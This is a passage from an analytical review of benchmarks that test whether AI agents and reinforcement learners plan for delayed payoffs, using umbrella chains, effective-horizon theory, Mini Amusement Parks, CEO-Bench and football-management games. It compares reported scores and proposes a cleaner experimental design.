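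Two of the experiments use an "umbrella" chain. The agent chooses at the start whether to take an umbrella, its later choices make no difference, and the reward comes at the end. One experiment varies the length of the chain from 1 to 100 steps to test credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. The other keeps the delay fixed and varies the number of irrelevant features the agent sees, also from 1 to 100. An agent that learns long chains but fails when there are many irrelevant features has trouble with finding the relevant facts, not with the delay.

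Another experiment, the discounting chain, offers rewards at different times to show whether an agent undervalues late ones. Many learning agents discount, which means they value a reward slightly less for each step they have to wait. Suppose one chain gives a reward of 1 after 10 steps and another gives 1.1 after 100. An agent that discounts by 1% a step chooses the early reward, while one that discounts by 0.1% narrowly prefers the late one. Both agents may predict the rewards perfectly and differ only in how they weigh the delay.

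Random rewards along the way make a chain harder to learn but no harder to plan. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) uses chains of 5 to 50 steps, modelled on the umbrella task, in which the first action decides whether the final reward is 1 or −1. In some versions, each step in between also gives a random reward of 1 or −1. Over 28 such steps, these random rewards typically shift the total by about 5, while the first action changes it by only 2. A longer noisy chain therefore takes more episodes to learn, but an agent that knows the rules still has only the first action to choose.

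A delay can also test memory. In the memory length experiment, the agent sees a signal on the first step and has to choose the matching action on the last, up to 100 steps later. One agent that Osband and colleagues tested did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because they had trained its network on stretches of 30 steps.

"Deep sea" is the experiment most like a delayed investment. The agent moves down a grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step. Each move right carries a small penalty, but an agent that moves right at every step gets a reward of 1 and loses only 0.01 in total. A greedy agent always goes left and gets nothing. An agent that explores at random does hardly better, since in a grid of 50 rows its chance of moving right every time is about one in $10^{15}$. Of the three learning agents tested, only the one designed for efficient exploration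 coped with larger grids. Anyone who had read the rules could solve deep sea at once, so failure shows that an agent can't find a distant reward, not that it is unwilling to wait for one.

The same agent could do well on one ability and badly on another. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, was quite good at credit assignment but very poor at memory and exploration. The agent whose network could carry information from step to step was the only one to beat chance on memory, and it typically did worse than DQN on everything else. A single score from a long game would have combined these results.

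A chain in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, separates delay from episode length, which the umbrella length experiment doesn't fully do because its episode ends when the reward arrives. At every step, the agent can take a small reward and go back to the start, or move one place along towards a much larger reward, after which it begins the chain again. Going for the large reward is the better policy if the number of steps in the chain is smaller than the ratio of the large reward to the small one. If that ratio is 100, it is better on a chain of 50 steps but not on a chain of 150. In either case, the agent only has to look ahead to the end of the chain, whether the episode lasts 1,000 steps or 100,000.

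### How much lookahead a game needs

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a way to measure how much lookahead a game needs. They wanted to explain why standard learning algorithms, which explore mostly at random, master some games and fail completely at others of similar length.

Their measure is based on a deliberately crude player. At each step, the player tries every available action many times, each time playing randomly to the end of the episode and recording the total reward. Each run of random play is called a rollout. The player then takes the action with the highest average total. This choice is greedy, but the averages include rewards through the end of the episode, whereas the greedy agent in the workshop counts only the reward from the current step.

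Sometimes random play is too poor a guide, and the player picks a wrong action however many rollouts it uses. In that case, it can look ahead $k$ steps by trying every sequence of $k$ actions and using random rollouts only to judge what comes afterwards. The basic version has $k = 1$. With $A$ actions available at each step, there are $A^k$ sequences to try, so each extra step of lookahead multiplies the work by $A$.

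The effective horizon combines the lookahead with the number of rollouts:

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of rollouts per sequence that gives the player at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The logarithm converts rollouts into an equivalent number of search steps. With three actions, $k = 1$ and 81 rollouts for each action, the formula gives $1 + 4 = 5$. The player uses 243 rollouts to make its choice, as many as there are possible sequences of five actions.

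The number of rollouts matters because the difference in average reward between actions may be so small under random play that the player needs an enormous number of rollouts to detect it. Suppose a game has two actions and 20 steps, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. Random play finds the reward once in 524,288 attempts on average after the correct first action, and never after the wrong one. The correct action has the higher average reward, so $k = 1$ is enough in principle, but the number of rollouts needed makes the effective horizon about as long as the game.

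If every correct action earns a reward instead, the effective horizon is short and barely depends on the length of the game. When Laidlaw and colleagues move all these rewards to the last step, the effective horizon doesn't change. A random player continues to the end of the episode in both cases, so it collects the same total whether the rewards arrive early or late. By this measure, delaying a payoff doesn't in itself make a game harder.

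The lookahead a game requires can even fall as the game gets longer. Suppose random play in the workshop means tossing a coin each day to decide whether to buy any machine the player can afford. In the 100-day game, the player can get both purchases right by averaging the results of random play. In the 50-day game, the same method leads it to buy machine B on day 35, which is a mistake. Random play would almost certainly buy B a few days later and lose even more, so buying it at once looks better than waiting. The player needs an exact search of the next 14 days to find that it should buy nothing.

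### What the games showed

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these quantities for 155 deterministic environments, in which the same actions always have the same results. The environments were 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 environments, a player that knew the averages exactly needed no lookahead beyond $k = 1$. In nearly all the others, a very small $k$ was enough.

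The first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. If only length mattered, an algorithm could need about $10^{25}$ steps of practice to find the best policy in the worst case. DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million, as did PPO, another common learning algorithm.

PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77% of the environments where $k = 1$ was enough and in 29% of the rest. The effective horizon also predicted how much training PPO needed when it succeeded, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case estimate based only on episode length and the number of actions. So length was a poor guide to difficulty, at least for agents that learn by trial and error.

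The researchers also changed the payoffs directly by making 77 new versions of the grid worlds with rewards added along the way, using a method that leaves the best policy unchanged. The effective horizon predicted the resulting change in practice time only moderately well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, the number of steps ahead an agent must consider rewards, did worse for PPO but better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70. Payoff placement clearly affects how quickly agents learn, but the effective horizon may not be the best summary of that effect.

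Business simulations may have much longer effective horizons than these games. An agent that acted at random in a theme park would keep starting research it couldn't pay for, and most of its parks would probably end up nearly worthless whatever it did first. It would then be hard to tell from random play which first action was best. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a full table of the game's states, which is impractical for a park with thousands of possible layouts. The definition also assumes a deterministic game, but the guests' behavior is partly random.

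### Learning when episodes are long

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes an agent needs for learning must grow in proportion to the length of each episode. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020).

Their theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 in any episode. This normalisation makes the comparison fair, because otherwise longer games would offer larger totals and the same error would be a smaller part of them. The theorem states that an algorithm can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, using at most

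$$\text{poly}\left(|S|,\ |A|,\ \log H,\ \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},\ \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes. In this formula, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and "poly" means that the bound grows no faster than some fixed power of each quantity in the brackets. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles $\log H$. In the detailed version of the theorem, this raises the bound by a factor of eight at most, whereas a bound proportional to length would rise by a factor of 100.

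The theorem is stated in episodes, and a longer episode still takes more actions. It also doesn't account for computation. The algorithm in the proof evaluates a set of policies too large for any computer to work through, except on the smallest problems.

The number of states, $|S|$, is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to business games. The bound grows with roughly the fifth power of $|S|$, which is manageable for a small maze. But in a simulated company, every different cash balance is a different state, and a longer run can reach many more of them, so the bound could still grow quickly with length.

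Language-model agents also differ from the learner in the theorem. They often get a single scored attempt, and they start with a lot of general knowledge. They may also fail to carry out a policy they have chosen, which the theorem doesn't cover. So the theorem rules out one general reason for thinking long tasks must be harder to learn, but it doesn't predict how an agent's score will change between a 50-day park and a 100-day one.

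### Traps in a graph of facts

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to language models. (This is not the team behind HORIZON.) They argue that a model reasoning step by step acts greedily, because it picks whichever next step looks most plausible. They therefore distinguish reasoning from planning, which they say requires an agent to evaluate the future results of its actions.

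The argument begins with a proof that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. For any agent that scores action *a* above action *b*, one can construct a game in which *a* earns no reward and *b* leads, one step later, to a reward of $M$. The agent gets 0 and the best policy gets $M$, which can be as large as one likes. The game is only two steps long, so its length does not explain the failure.

Beam search doesn't solve the problem, even though it follows several partial paths at once. It keeps a fixed number of paths, say eight, and drops the rest. If nine useless actions score higher than the good one, it drops the good one immediately. An agent that looks one step past its first move would see the reward and choose correctly.

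But the game's designer can defeat any fixed lookahead by putting the rewards just beyond it. If an agent looks $k$ steps ahead in an episode of $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues show that in the worst case it can miss at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

rewards of the largest size. With the four-step lookahead that GPT-5 Nano used in Mini Amusement Parks, that would be 19 rewards over 100 steps. The absolute loss grows with length. The normalised score in their construction is zero at every length, because the agent misses every reward there is.

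In the main experiments, an agent answers questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. To find the currency of the country where a singer was born, for example, it might go from the singer to a birthplace, then to a country, then to a currency. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

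They then identified "myopic traps", which are first steps that score among the best on immediate plausibility but lead somewhere much worse than another available step, either because the answer is no longer reachable or because the path to it is much longer. Every question in this analysis also had at least one good first step.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing steps: taking the step with the highest immediate score, beam search with eight paths, looking two steps ahead, and their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates several possible futures three steps deep, has a language model compare the outcomes, and uses the results to revise its estimates of the earlier steps. It then takes one step and plans again. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

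| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The large differences in the first column are good evidence that looking ahead helps an agent avoid traps. Beam search fell into more traps than the simplest method, so considering more options did not have the same benefit. The error positions are harder to interpret. On WebQSP, one of the three sets, FLARE's first error came at step 3.2 on average, although most questions need only one or two steps.

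Wang and colleagues also controlled the first step each method took. All the methods performed equally well when forced to start correctly, and all failed when forced into a trap. They conclude that early short-sighted choices are the main cause of the decline on longer questions.

This would be strong causal evidence, but the paper reports it in one sentence, without figures. The tasks may also make the result look more general than it is. In a two-step question, a correct first step is half of the solution, which leaves little for a planner to improve. Some traps make the answer unreachable by definition, so an agent forced into one was certain to fail. In a management game, by contrast, an agent still has hundreds of decisions to make after a good opening and can often recover from a bad one.

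### Whether the results apply to current reasoning models

The experiment's design was partly responsible for the agent's short-sightedness. In the simplest method, the harness takes the step with the highest immediate score, so the agent can't choose a less plausible step that would lead to a better outcome later. The results show that this way of selecting steps works badly, but not that a model left to reason freely would use it.

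The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026. The diagnostic experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the wider tests included models up to GPT-4o. The larger models in that range still had the problem. On the harder of the two main question sets, in one agent framework, GPT-4o answered 58.2% of questions correctly with the simplest method and 73.6% with FLARE. The small Llama model with FLARE reached 58.1%, almost the same as GPT-4o without it. None of these models was trained to reason at length before acting, as current leading models are.

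A current reasoning model can consider an action, predict its likely consequences, and revise its choice before acting. The proof about greedy policies doesn't apply to such a model if its final choice takes those consequences into account. The proof assumes that the agent's scores are fixed, then constructs a game in which choosing by those scores fails. A model that reads the rules of the new game may score the actions differently.

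The paper's own results suggest that training may provide much of the benefit of FLARE. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent that chose step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit the trained policy with partial lookahead. They also argue that agents must plan explicitly while acting to behave coherently over long tasks, but the near tie only weakly supports this claim.

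Agents with programming tools can also write their own forecasts, as Claude Fable 5 did in CEO-Bench. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the agent's assumptions, whereas lookahead in the graph tasks used the true links between facts. The lookahead experiments in Mini Amusement Parks showed how much this difference can matter.

The paper shows that choosing whichever step looks best right now can fail in very short tasks, and that a little lookahead can prevent many of those failures. It is only weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, and it isn't direct evidence about investment, because a step in the graph doesn't use up money the agent could have spent on something else.

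### The price of a controlled task

In a controlled task, the designers decide in advance which few things can matter. In the umbrella chain, the only important decision is always the first. In a theme park game, much of the difficulty is noticing that janitors are worth researching when the player has dozens of other options, so an agent could pass every chain experiment and still not think to research them.

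Even researchers who favour simple tasks disagree about how simple they should be. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise the Behaviour Suite and similar collections as "artificially constructed to have understandable properties" and prefer existing games. But they also had to simplify, leaving out randomness and shortening some games so that they could list every state. On longer versions of seven Atari games, their crude player beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more. This suggests that their findings are not limited to short episodes, although Atari games are very different from running a company.

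Osband and colleagues suggest using their suite to find out why an agent fails at a more ambitious test, not to replace such tests. If a learning agent does badly at a large game and also can't assign credit over more than 20 steps in a small one, its designers have a likely cause to work on. Running the whole suite on DQN cost less than $6 in 2019.

The same diagnosis is harder with language models. They can often solve a small task from a description of its rules, or by writing a short program, without having to learn from delayed rewards as the original agents did. Passing such a task is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a business whose rules they have to discover.

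A compromise would be to keep a business simulation intact and change only its payoffs. CEO-Bench, for instance, could hold the run at 500 days and vary how long product research takes to improve sales, adjusting the size of the improvement so that research stays equally profitable over the whole run. If an agent then invested less as the delay grew, that would be fairly direct evidence of short-sightedness. But it would not show whether the agent had failed to foresee the benefit or had never discovered that research produced one.

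## Does a lower score on a harder mode show weaker planning?

GPT-5's score in Mini Amusement Parks halved between easy and medium mode. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues take drops like this as a sign that current models are short-sighted, but this follows only if an agent that planned equally well in both modes would get the same score. Several other things change between the modes, and most of them could lower an agent's score even if it planned well.

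### What changes between easy and medium

| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 days | 100 days |
| On sale at the start | All four tiers | Yellow tier only |
| Research | None | Unlocks the other three tiers |
| Share of the game in the agent's view | 10% | 5% |
| Average human record, November 2025 | $835,300 | $2,062,700 |
| Average human record, July 2026 | $1,444,600 | About $2.4 million |

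(The last medium figure is the one that the July scores imply.)

Medium's fifty extra days should help almost any player, but its locked tiers can only hurt, because a player on easy can buy everything that a player on medium can, sooner and without paying for research. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the park grows, since research takes a far larger share of a small park's income than of a large one's. Anything that keeps a park small, including badly placed rides and wasted mornings, therefore hurts an agent more on medium. The workshop's wasteful planner fell behind in the longer game for a similar reason.

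Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner for up to 100 million simulated days, with simple rules choosing its prices and building sites. It also did worse on the harder mode, scoring 7.83% on easy and 2.08% on medium, a steeper fall than GPT-5's. Its training discounted rewards by only 0.5% a day, so a dollar earned 50 days later still counted as 78 cents. The agent may never have discovered that research is worthwhile, since a day of research lowers the park's value at once and helps only if the right purchases follow. An agent can therefore get the same low score because it can't find a good investment or because it won't wait for the returns.

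Memory may also matter more on medium, because the language models could see only their last five states and actions. Each day's report lists the current research topics and unlocked tiers, so an agent can see what it is researching. But an agent that decided on day 20 to save for a blue Ferris wheel would have to work out the reason again about a week later. On easy, it could often have bought the ride before then.

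The lower scores could also be due to chance. Each model played nine games per mode, and the standard deviations are about as large as the scores. In the July figures, GPT-5 scored 8.80% ± 8.49 on easy and 4.44% ± 4.01 on medium. That is a drop of 4.4 points, with a standard error of 3.1 if the runs are independent. None of the language models had a drop as large as twice its standard error. Five of the six scored lower on medium, which is harder to attribute to chance. But all six are measured against the same human records, so one exceptional human game on medium would lower every model's score there.

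Practice in the sandbox also reduced GPT-5's drop between the modes. In the July figures, its score fell by a quarter instead of half, although the modes required as much planning as before. The change is only suggestive because the spreads are so wide.

### Whose score counts as 100%

Between November and July, the human record rose by 73% on easy and by about 16% on medium as people kept playing. The models' games stayed the same, but their apparent loss on the harder mode shrank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 68% of its score between the modes on the November figures and 54% on the July figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss fell from 84% to 71%.

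According to Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, people on the leaderboard typically get their best scores after five or six complete games. That is 500 to 600 days of experience on medium and half as much on easy. The models had either no practice or 100 days in the sandbox. If practice helps people more on medium, where they have to learn when research is worth its price, the human record will be harder to match there, and that alone will lower the models' scores.

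Using another player as the reference can reverse the result. GPT-5's average park was worth 1.19 times the trained reinforcement learner's on easy and 1.72 times on medium, so by that measure GPT-5 did better on the harder mode. The reinforcement learner isn't a better reference than expert humans, but the comparison shows how much a change in a normalised score can depend on the reference player.

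The right human comparison depends on the question. Expert records show how much room for improvement remains. To find out how medium difficulty affects a competent newcomer's score, researchers would need to test people who get the manual and either a single attempt or the same 100 days of practice.

Raw park values avoid the problem with the reference, and they also fell for the four stronger models. However, this drop doesn't distinguish poor planning from the effects of the lock, a short memory or a slow start.

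### What four days of foresight can show

If medium mode mainly tests foresight, lookahead should help more there than in easy mode. But four days of lookahead raised GPT-5 Nano's score by a similar factor in both modes, about 3.3 on easy and 3.6 on medium. Each ratio has a standard error of more than 1, so the true gain on medium could be much larger than on easy, or smaller.

The pattern also differs by layout. On two of the three, lookahead multiplied park values by more on easy (4.3 and 2.5 times) than on medium (2.2 and 2.1 times). Medium's slightly higher average comes entirely from the islands layout, where park value rose 21-fold on medium and eightfold on easy.

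A mode that demands more planning should show a larger gain only if the lookahead is long enough to include the payoffs. Suppose one day of slow research were enough to unlock the blue carousel. The research costs $2,000 and adds $1,500 to the park's value. The carousel then costs $1,500 and could be sold for $990. Together, they lower the park's value by $1,010. An agent that researched on the first day and built on the second would have three days of fares within its four-day lookahead, so the carousel would have to bring in about $337 a day to break even. The entire small sample park described earlier took in $213 a day.

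Looking four days ahead would therefore make research seem like a bad investment for that park, even if research would earn back many times its cost by day 100. The lookahead could still improve pricing, staffing and the choice of cheap rides, which matter in both modes. Those improvements would produce similar gains in both modes, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found, whether or not medium mode needs much more planning.

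The search was also limited because each morning the harness compared only five continuations, all proposed by GPT-5 Nano itself. If none included research, the simulator could not show that research was worthwhile, however far ahead it ran.

### A shorter run and weaker competitors in CEO-Bench

Chen and colleagues changed one thing at a time in CEO-Bench. No model finished the 50-day version with more than its starting $1 million, so the length of the full game can't be the only obstacle.

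But the shorter game also leaves less time for investments to pay off. The scripted baseline, which beat every model over 500 days, would spend about $310,000 on development and $23,000 on advertising in the first 50 days. It starts advertising only on day 20, and its most expensive plan costs $55 a month. To recover its development and advertising spending, it would need about 6,000 payments at that price within a month of its first advertisement, not counting server costs. It would probably have finished below $1 million too.

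The short game still tests planning, because the agents knew when it would end and a good planner would have spent very little. It would help to compare scores with a baseline that does nothing, which would lose only the unavoidable running costs. A model that finished just below $1 million may have played almost perfectly, while one that lost much more than the baseline either invested when it shouldn't have or invested badly.

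The other experiment tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the 500 days but weakened the competition. Competitors in CEO-Bench make customers expect more, partly on a preset schedule and partly in response to the agent's improvements. In the normal game, a response can cancel between 20% and 50% of the agent's quality lead. Chen and colleagues tried fixed responses of 10%, 20% and 30%, a version with only the preset schedule, and one with no competitor. Weaker competitors generally made the game easier, and removing them made it much easier.

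Difficulty can therefore change a lot while the length stays the same. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a changing world is a crucial part of the challenge. It may be, but competitors also reduce the return on investment. If each response cancels 35% of the lead, an improvement keeps only 27% of its advantage after three responses. Without competitors, it keeps its full advantage, so even an agent that never adapted would earn more from the same spending. Running the scripted baseline with and without competitors would show how much of the gain from removing them is unrelated to adapting.

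### More duties in the same season

The two modes of Mini Amusement Parks differ in both length and what the player has to manage. *FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026) varies these separately in an open-source football-management game. An agent can run a club for one, three or ten seasons. It can act as a coach, who picks the team and tactics; a recruiter, who also scouts and buys players; or a manager, who can also sell players, negotiates over offers and is responsible for the budgets. Researchers can also change the language model and the harness while keeping the simulated world the same.

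Agents play the same seeds, and the simulator uses separate random number streams for days, matches and scouting, much as CEO-Bench does. Zang also ran a greedy script on 100 seeds for each set of duties and each type of club. The script gets the same information as the agents and takes the permitted action that scores highest on a fixed formula.

Each entry in the table is the average number of league points per season over 32 seasons. Pi is a minimal harness designed for coding agents. The other two columns use Zang's own harness, which keeps no memory between decisions.

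| Duties | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro in Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 46.1 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| Recruiter | 58.1 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Manager | 46.8 | 56.8 | 60.9 |

Buying a player is a mild form of delayed investment, since the club pays now and benefits over later matches. Adding that option raised every agent's points by 12 or more, so a mode with more to plan doesn't have to produce lower raw scores. Zang gave the agents a new option without taking anything away, whereas medium mode in Mini Amusement Parks adds research and locks most of the shop.

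GPT-5.6 then lost nearly all of its gain when it became a manager. In paired seasons, it earned 11.3 fewer points as a manager than as a recruiter (standard error 2.3). The season did not get longer, and the number of decisions hardly changed, rising from 47.0 to 47.9 in the DeepSeek runs with Zang's harness.

The action records show that GPT-5.6 skipped 1.1% of its decisions as a recruiter, meaning that it took no action and let the game continue, and 57.9% as a manager. The new duties took up little of its time, because incoming offers accounted for only 18 of its 1,544 decision points as a manager. It had stopped doing work it had done as a recruiter. On the same 1,216 matchdays, its rate of skipped decisions rose from 0.2% to 58.0%, with an increase in all 32 pairs of seasons.

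It made no invalid commands in either role. Its bids for players fell from about 5.9 a season to 1.3, but clubs accepted a slightly larger share of them. The manager finished with £5.8 million more cash, but its squad was worth less, so the club's net value was no better. The extra cash therefore didn't make up for the lost points.

The records suggest that poor planning of a club's finances over a season is unlikely to fully explain GPT-5.6's lower score, since it wouldn't stop an agent from picking its team. Zang describes the behaviour as passivity and doesn't establish its cause. Becoming a manager adds four commands and responsibility for two budgets at once, so any of these could have triggered it. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost less than two points at the same step in either harness, so the extra duties don't cause a large drop for every agent.

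This is good evidence that researchers should test the whole job. GPT-5.6 had shown that it could coach and recruit, but it largely stopped doing both when it had more to look after, and testing each skill alone would not have shown this.

Another of Zang's experiments increased the number of decisions without adding investments or simulated time. Coaches could make changes at four points during each match, which raised decisions per season from about 38 to about 190. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9.6 points on average over eight paired seasons, with a standard error of 3.8. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 3.4, which could be chance. Coaches were free to make no changes, so a perfect coach would have lost nothing. More decisions gave V4 Pro more chances to make a good plan worse, as those who emphasise execution would expect, but eight pairs is a small sample.

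The choice of reference matters in football too. GPT-5.6 earned slightly more points as a manager than as a coach. But its normalised score fell from 0.70 standard deviations above the greedy script to 0.08 above it, because the script also benefits from buying players. A reader who saw only the normalised scores would think GPT-5.6's team had got worse.

Zang mostly varied one factor at a time. For instance, the runs of three and ten seasons all gave the agent a manager's duties, so they can't show whether a longer run lowers a manager's score more than a coach's. Questions like that require testing every combination of factors.

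### A test that would isolate planning

Mini Amusement Parks would need four versions, with episodes of 50 and 100 days, each with and without research. All four should start with only the yellow tier on sale. The current easy mode wouldn't work as a version without research, because it also gives players the expensive rides from the first day. Starting cash, the number of past days shown and the scoring rule should be the same in all four.

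The table gives each agent's score in the workshop example as a percentage of the best possible result. The last column shows the scores when agents also receive a good plan, which is to buy machine A at once and machine B as soon as there is enough money.

| Agent | 50 days, no machines | 100 days, no machines | 50 days, machines | 100 days, machines | 100 days, machines, plan supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
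| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 89% | 37% | 100% |
| Wasteful planner | 88% | 85% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

One useful number is how much more a score falls with length when there are investments than when there are none:

$$D = (S_{100,\text{inv}} - S_{50,\text{inv}}) - (S_{100,\text{none}} - S_{50,\text{none}})$$

$S$ is the normalised score, the number is the episode length in days, and "inv" and "none" mean with and without investments. $D$ is −52 points for the greedy agent and −8 for the wasteful planner, so a negative $D$ wouldn't prove that an agent plans badly. The supplied plan separates the two more clearly, because it restores the greedy agent's score to 100% but doesn't improve the wasteful planner's.

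In a real game, a supplied plan also reveals facts about the game. An agent told to research janitors before the crowds arrive can infer that crowds make a mess. Another group of runs should therefore receive the relevant facts, such as how quickly dirt builds up, without any advice. If the facts help as much as the plan does, the agent could plan but lacked the facts it needed.

A greedy baseline in all four versions would show how much each one rewards foresight. If the greedy script gets close to the best known result, that version is a weak test of planning. Lookahead baselines of several depths, such as 4, 15 and 40 days, would show how far ahead a player needs to look. These baselines should choose from a wide range of actions that always includes research, so that a weak model's suggestions don't limit them. If medium demands more foresight, the gains from looking further ahead should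 level off early without research and continue at greater depths with it.

The four main views would lead researchers to expect different results:

- If long games with investments mainly test planning, agents should hold up well at both lengths without research and fall sharply in the long game with it. A good plan should recover most of the loss, and the facts alone should recover much less.
- If long games mainly test execution, scores should fall with length even when there is nothing to research, and a supplied plan should help little. The records should show errors that agents fail to correct.
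- If the difficulty lies in combining abilities, an agent might write a plan that works when a reliable script carries it out, and also follow a good plan when it receives one, yet do badly when it has to do both. It might also get worse when researchers add duties at the same length, as GPT-5.6 did.
- If payoff structure matters most, adding research or delaying its benefits should change scores more than doubling the length does, as long as both games leave time for the research to pay.

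Real agents' scores will probably drop for a mixture of causes, and the mixture may differ between models. The experiment could still measure how much of a drop each cause explains, which a comparison of two modes can't do.

This experiment would need more games than the published comparison had. If scores vary as much as GPT-5's did and games are not paired, a 4.4-point drop between two modes would take about 42 games in each mode to reach three standard errors. Detecting a $D$ of the same size would take about 84 games in each of the four versions. At the prices Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues paid for GPT-5, those games would cost about $2,000, compared with roughly $1,500 for all the experiments in their paper. The runs with supplied plans and facts would cost extra, but pairing seeds and layouts should reduce the number of games needed.

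## Are current agents short-sighted about investments?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best evidence on short-sightedness is how agents used their money. Short-sightedness can mean impatience or poor planning, which call for different remedies. An impatient agent foresees a larger payoff later but chooses a smaller one now. An agent that plans badly may accept a delay but buy the wrong things, or buy them in the wrong order.

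Both failings lead to low scores in the 100-day workshop. Suppose one agent foresees everything but values income 5% less for each day it has to wait. It buys neither machine and scores 37%, the same as the greedy agent. Another agent cares only about its cash on the last day but saves until it can afford both machines. It buys A on day 60 and B on day 70, and finishes with 1,500, or 43%.

### Twenty years at a football club

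FM-Bench, by Wang and colleagues at AnalogyAI (not the teams behind HORIZON or FLARE), puts each agent in charge of one of 16 clubs for 20 simulated years. All the clubs choose their first squad on the same budget. The simulation pauses 340 to 400 times for decisions, and at each pause the agent can take many actions, such as bidding for players, renewing contracts or changing the team.

The slow investments are young players, who start out weak and take years to mature, and upgrades to the stadium, training ground and youth academy. Nobody can see a player's true ability, and scouts' estimates are permanently biased. The club's board can fire the manager, who may then restart up to three times at a reduced score.

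The score combines league results, growth in net worth and squad value, all on logarithmic scales. If a club's gain in net worth doubles from 1,000M to 2,000M, its score rises by less than seven points, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in wealth.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models from July 2026 against scripted opponents, using three seeds for each model. The table shows some of the average scores, along with results from six people who each played once.

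| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 |
| Best human | 74.6 |
| Second-best human | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 |
| Scripted baseline | 17.1 |
| Other four humans | −3.8 to 5.4 |

The oracle is a script that has access to players' true abilities and the lowest price each seller will accept, but it must act through the same tools as the agents. Fable 5 came within five points of the oracle without that information. The scripted baseline follows sensible rules, such as keeping wages under 60% of revenue and upgrading facilities when it has plenty of cash, but it can't adjust them to the club's situation.

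None of the six people had played before, and the board permanently fired four of them. Several described mistakes that hurt them only later. Clicking through the early decisions seemed harmless because the game fields a short squad without warning the player, but the losses came seasons later. One player released cheap reserves to shorten a long list and later found that the club needed them when the first team got tired or injured.

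These players were newcomers, unlike the practised experts used as the reference in Mini Amusement Parks. The best of them would have ranked 13th among the 15 models. So most of these models handle delayed consequences better than a newcomer, at least in this game, although six people playing one seed are too small a sample for a precise comparison.

### How the better models spent

Wang and colleagues also computed rank correlations between measures of the models' behaviour and the models' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if they are exactly reversed.

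| Behaviour | Correlation with score | Claude Fable 5 | A weaker case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility and academy actions per season, before and during the last four years | −0.58 (for the change) | 2.4, then 0.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 2.4, then 3.3 |
| Cash at season's end as a share of net worth | −0.50 | 80% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 196% |
| Months left on a contract when renewal talks open | +0.45 | 18 | Claude Opus 4.8: 10 |

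The best evidence of foresight is that 11 of the 15 models made slow investments during the middle years and cut back near the end, as the planner in the workshop does. An agent that ignored later effects would never have upgraded an academy, so it would have had nothing to cut. Gemini 3.5 Flash was still building in year 19. Muse Spark 1.1 also increased its slow investment towards the end but finished fifth, so building late didn't always ruin a run.

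Total spending on facilities in FM-Bench did not correlate with the score, so there is no evidence that the weaker models invested too little in facilities overall. Some may have built too much and others too little, or the upgrades may not be worth much in this game. Nobody has published how much an academy upgrade earns, and one of the human players was never sure that investing in youth was worthwhile.

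Contract renewal is a simpler test of planning ahead, because the agent can see the expiry date years in advance. Fable 5 left only 4% of its renewal talks until the last six months of a contract, compared with 20% for Opus 4.8.

Agents that hold idle cash probably score lower partly because the scoring discounts large cash reserves more heavily than players. For example, if a club with 500M in cash and an annual wage bill of 100M spends 200M on players at their market value, its net worth rises by 100M the same day. Holding idle cash is also odd evidence of short-sightedness, because an agent that looked only at today's net worth would have bought the players.

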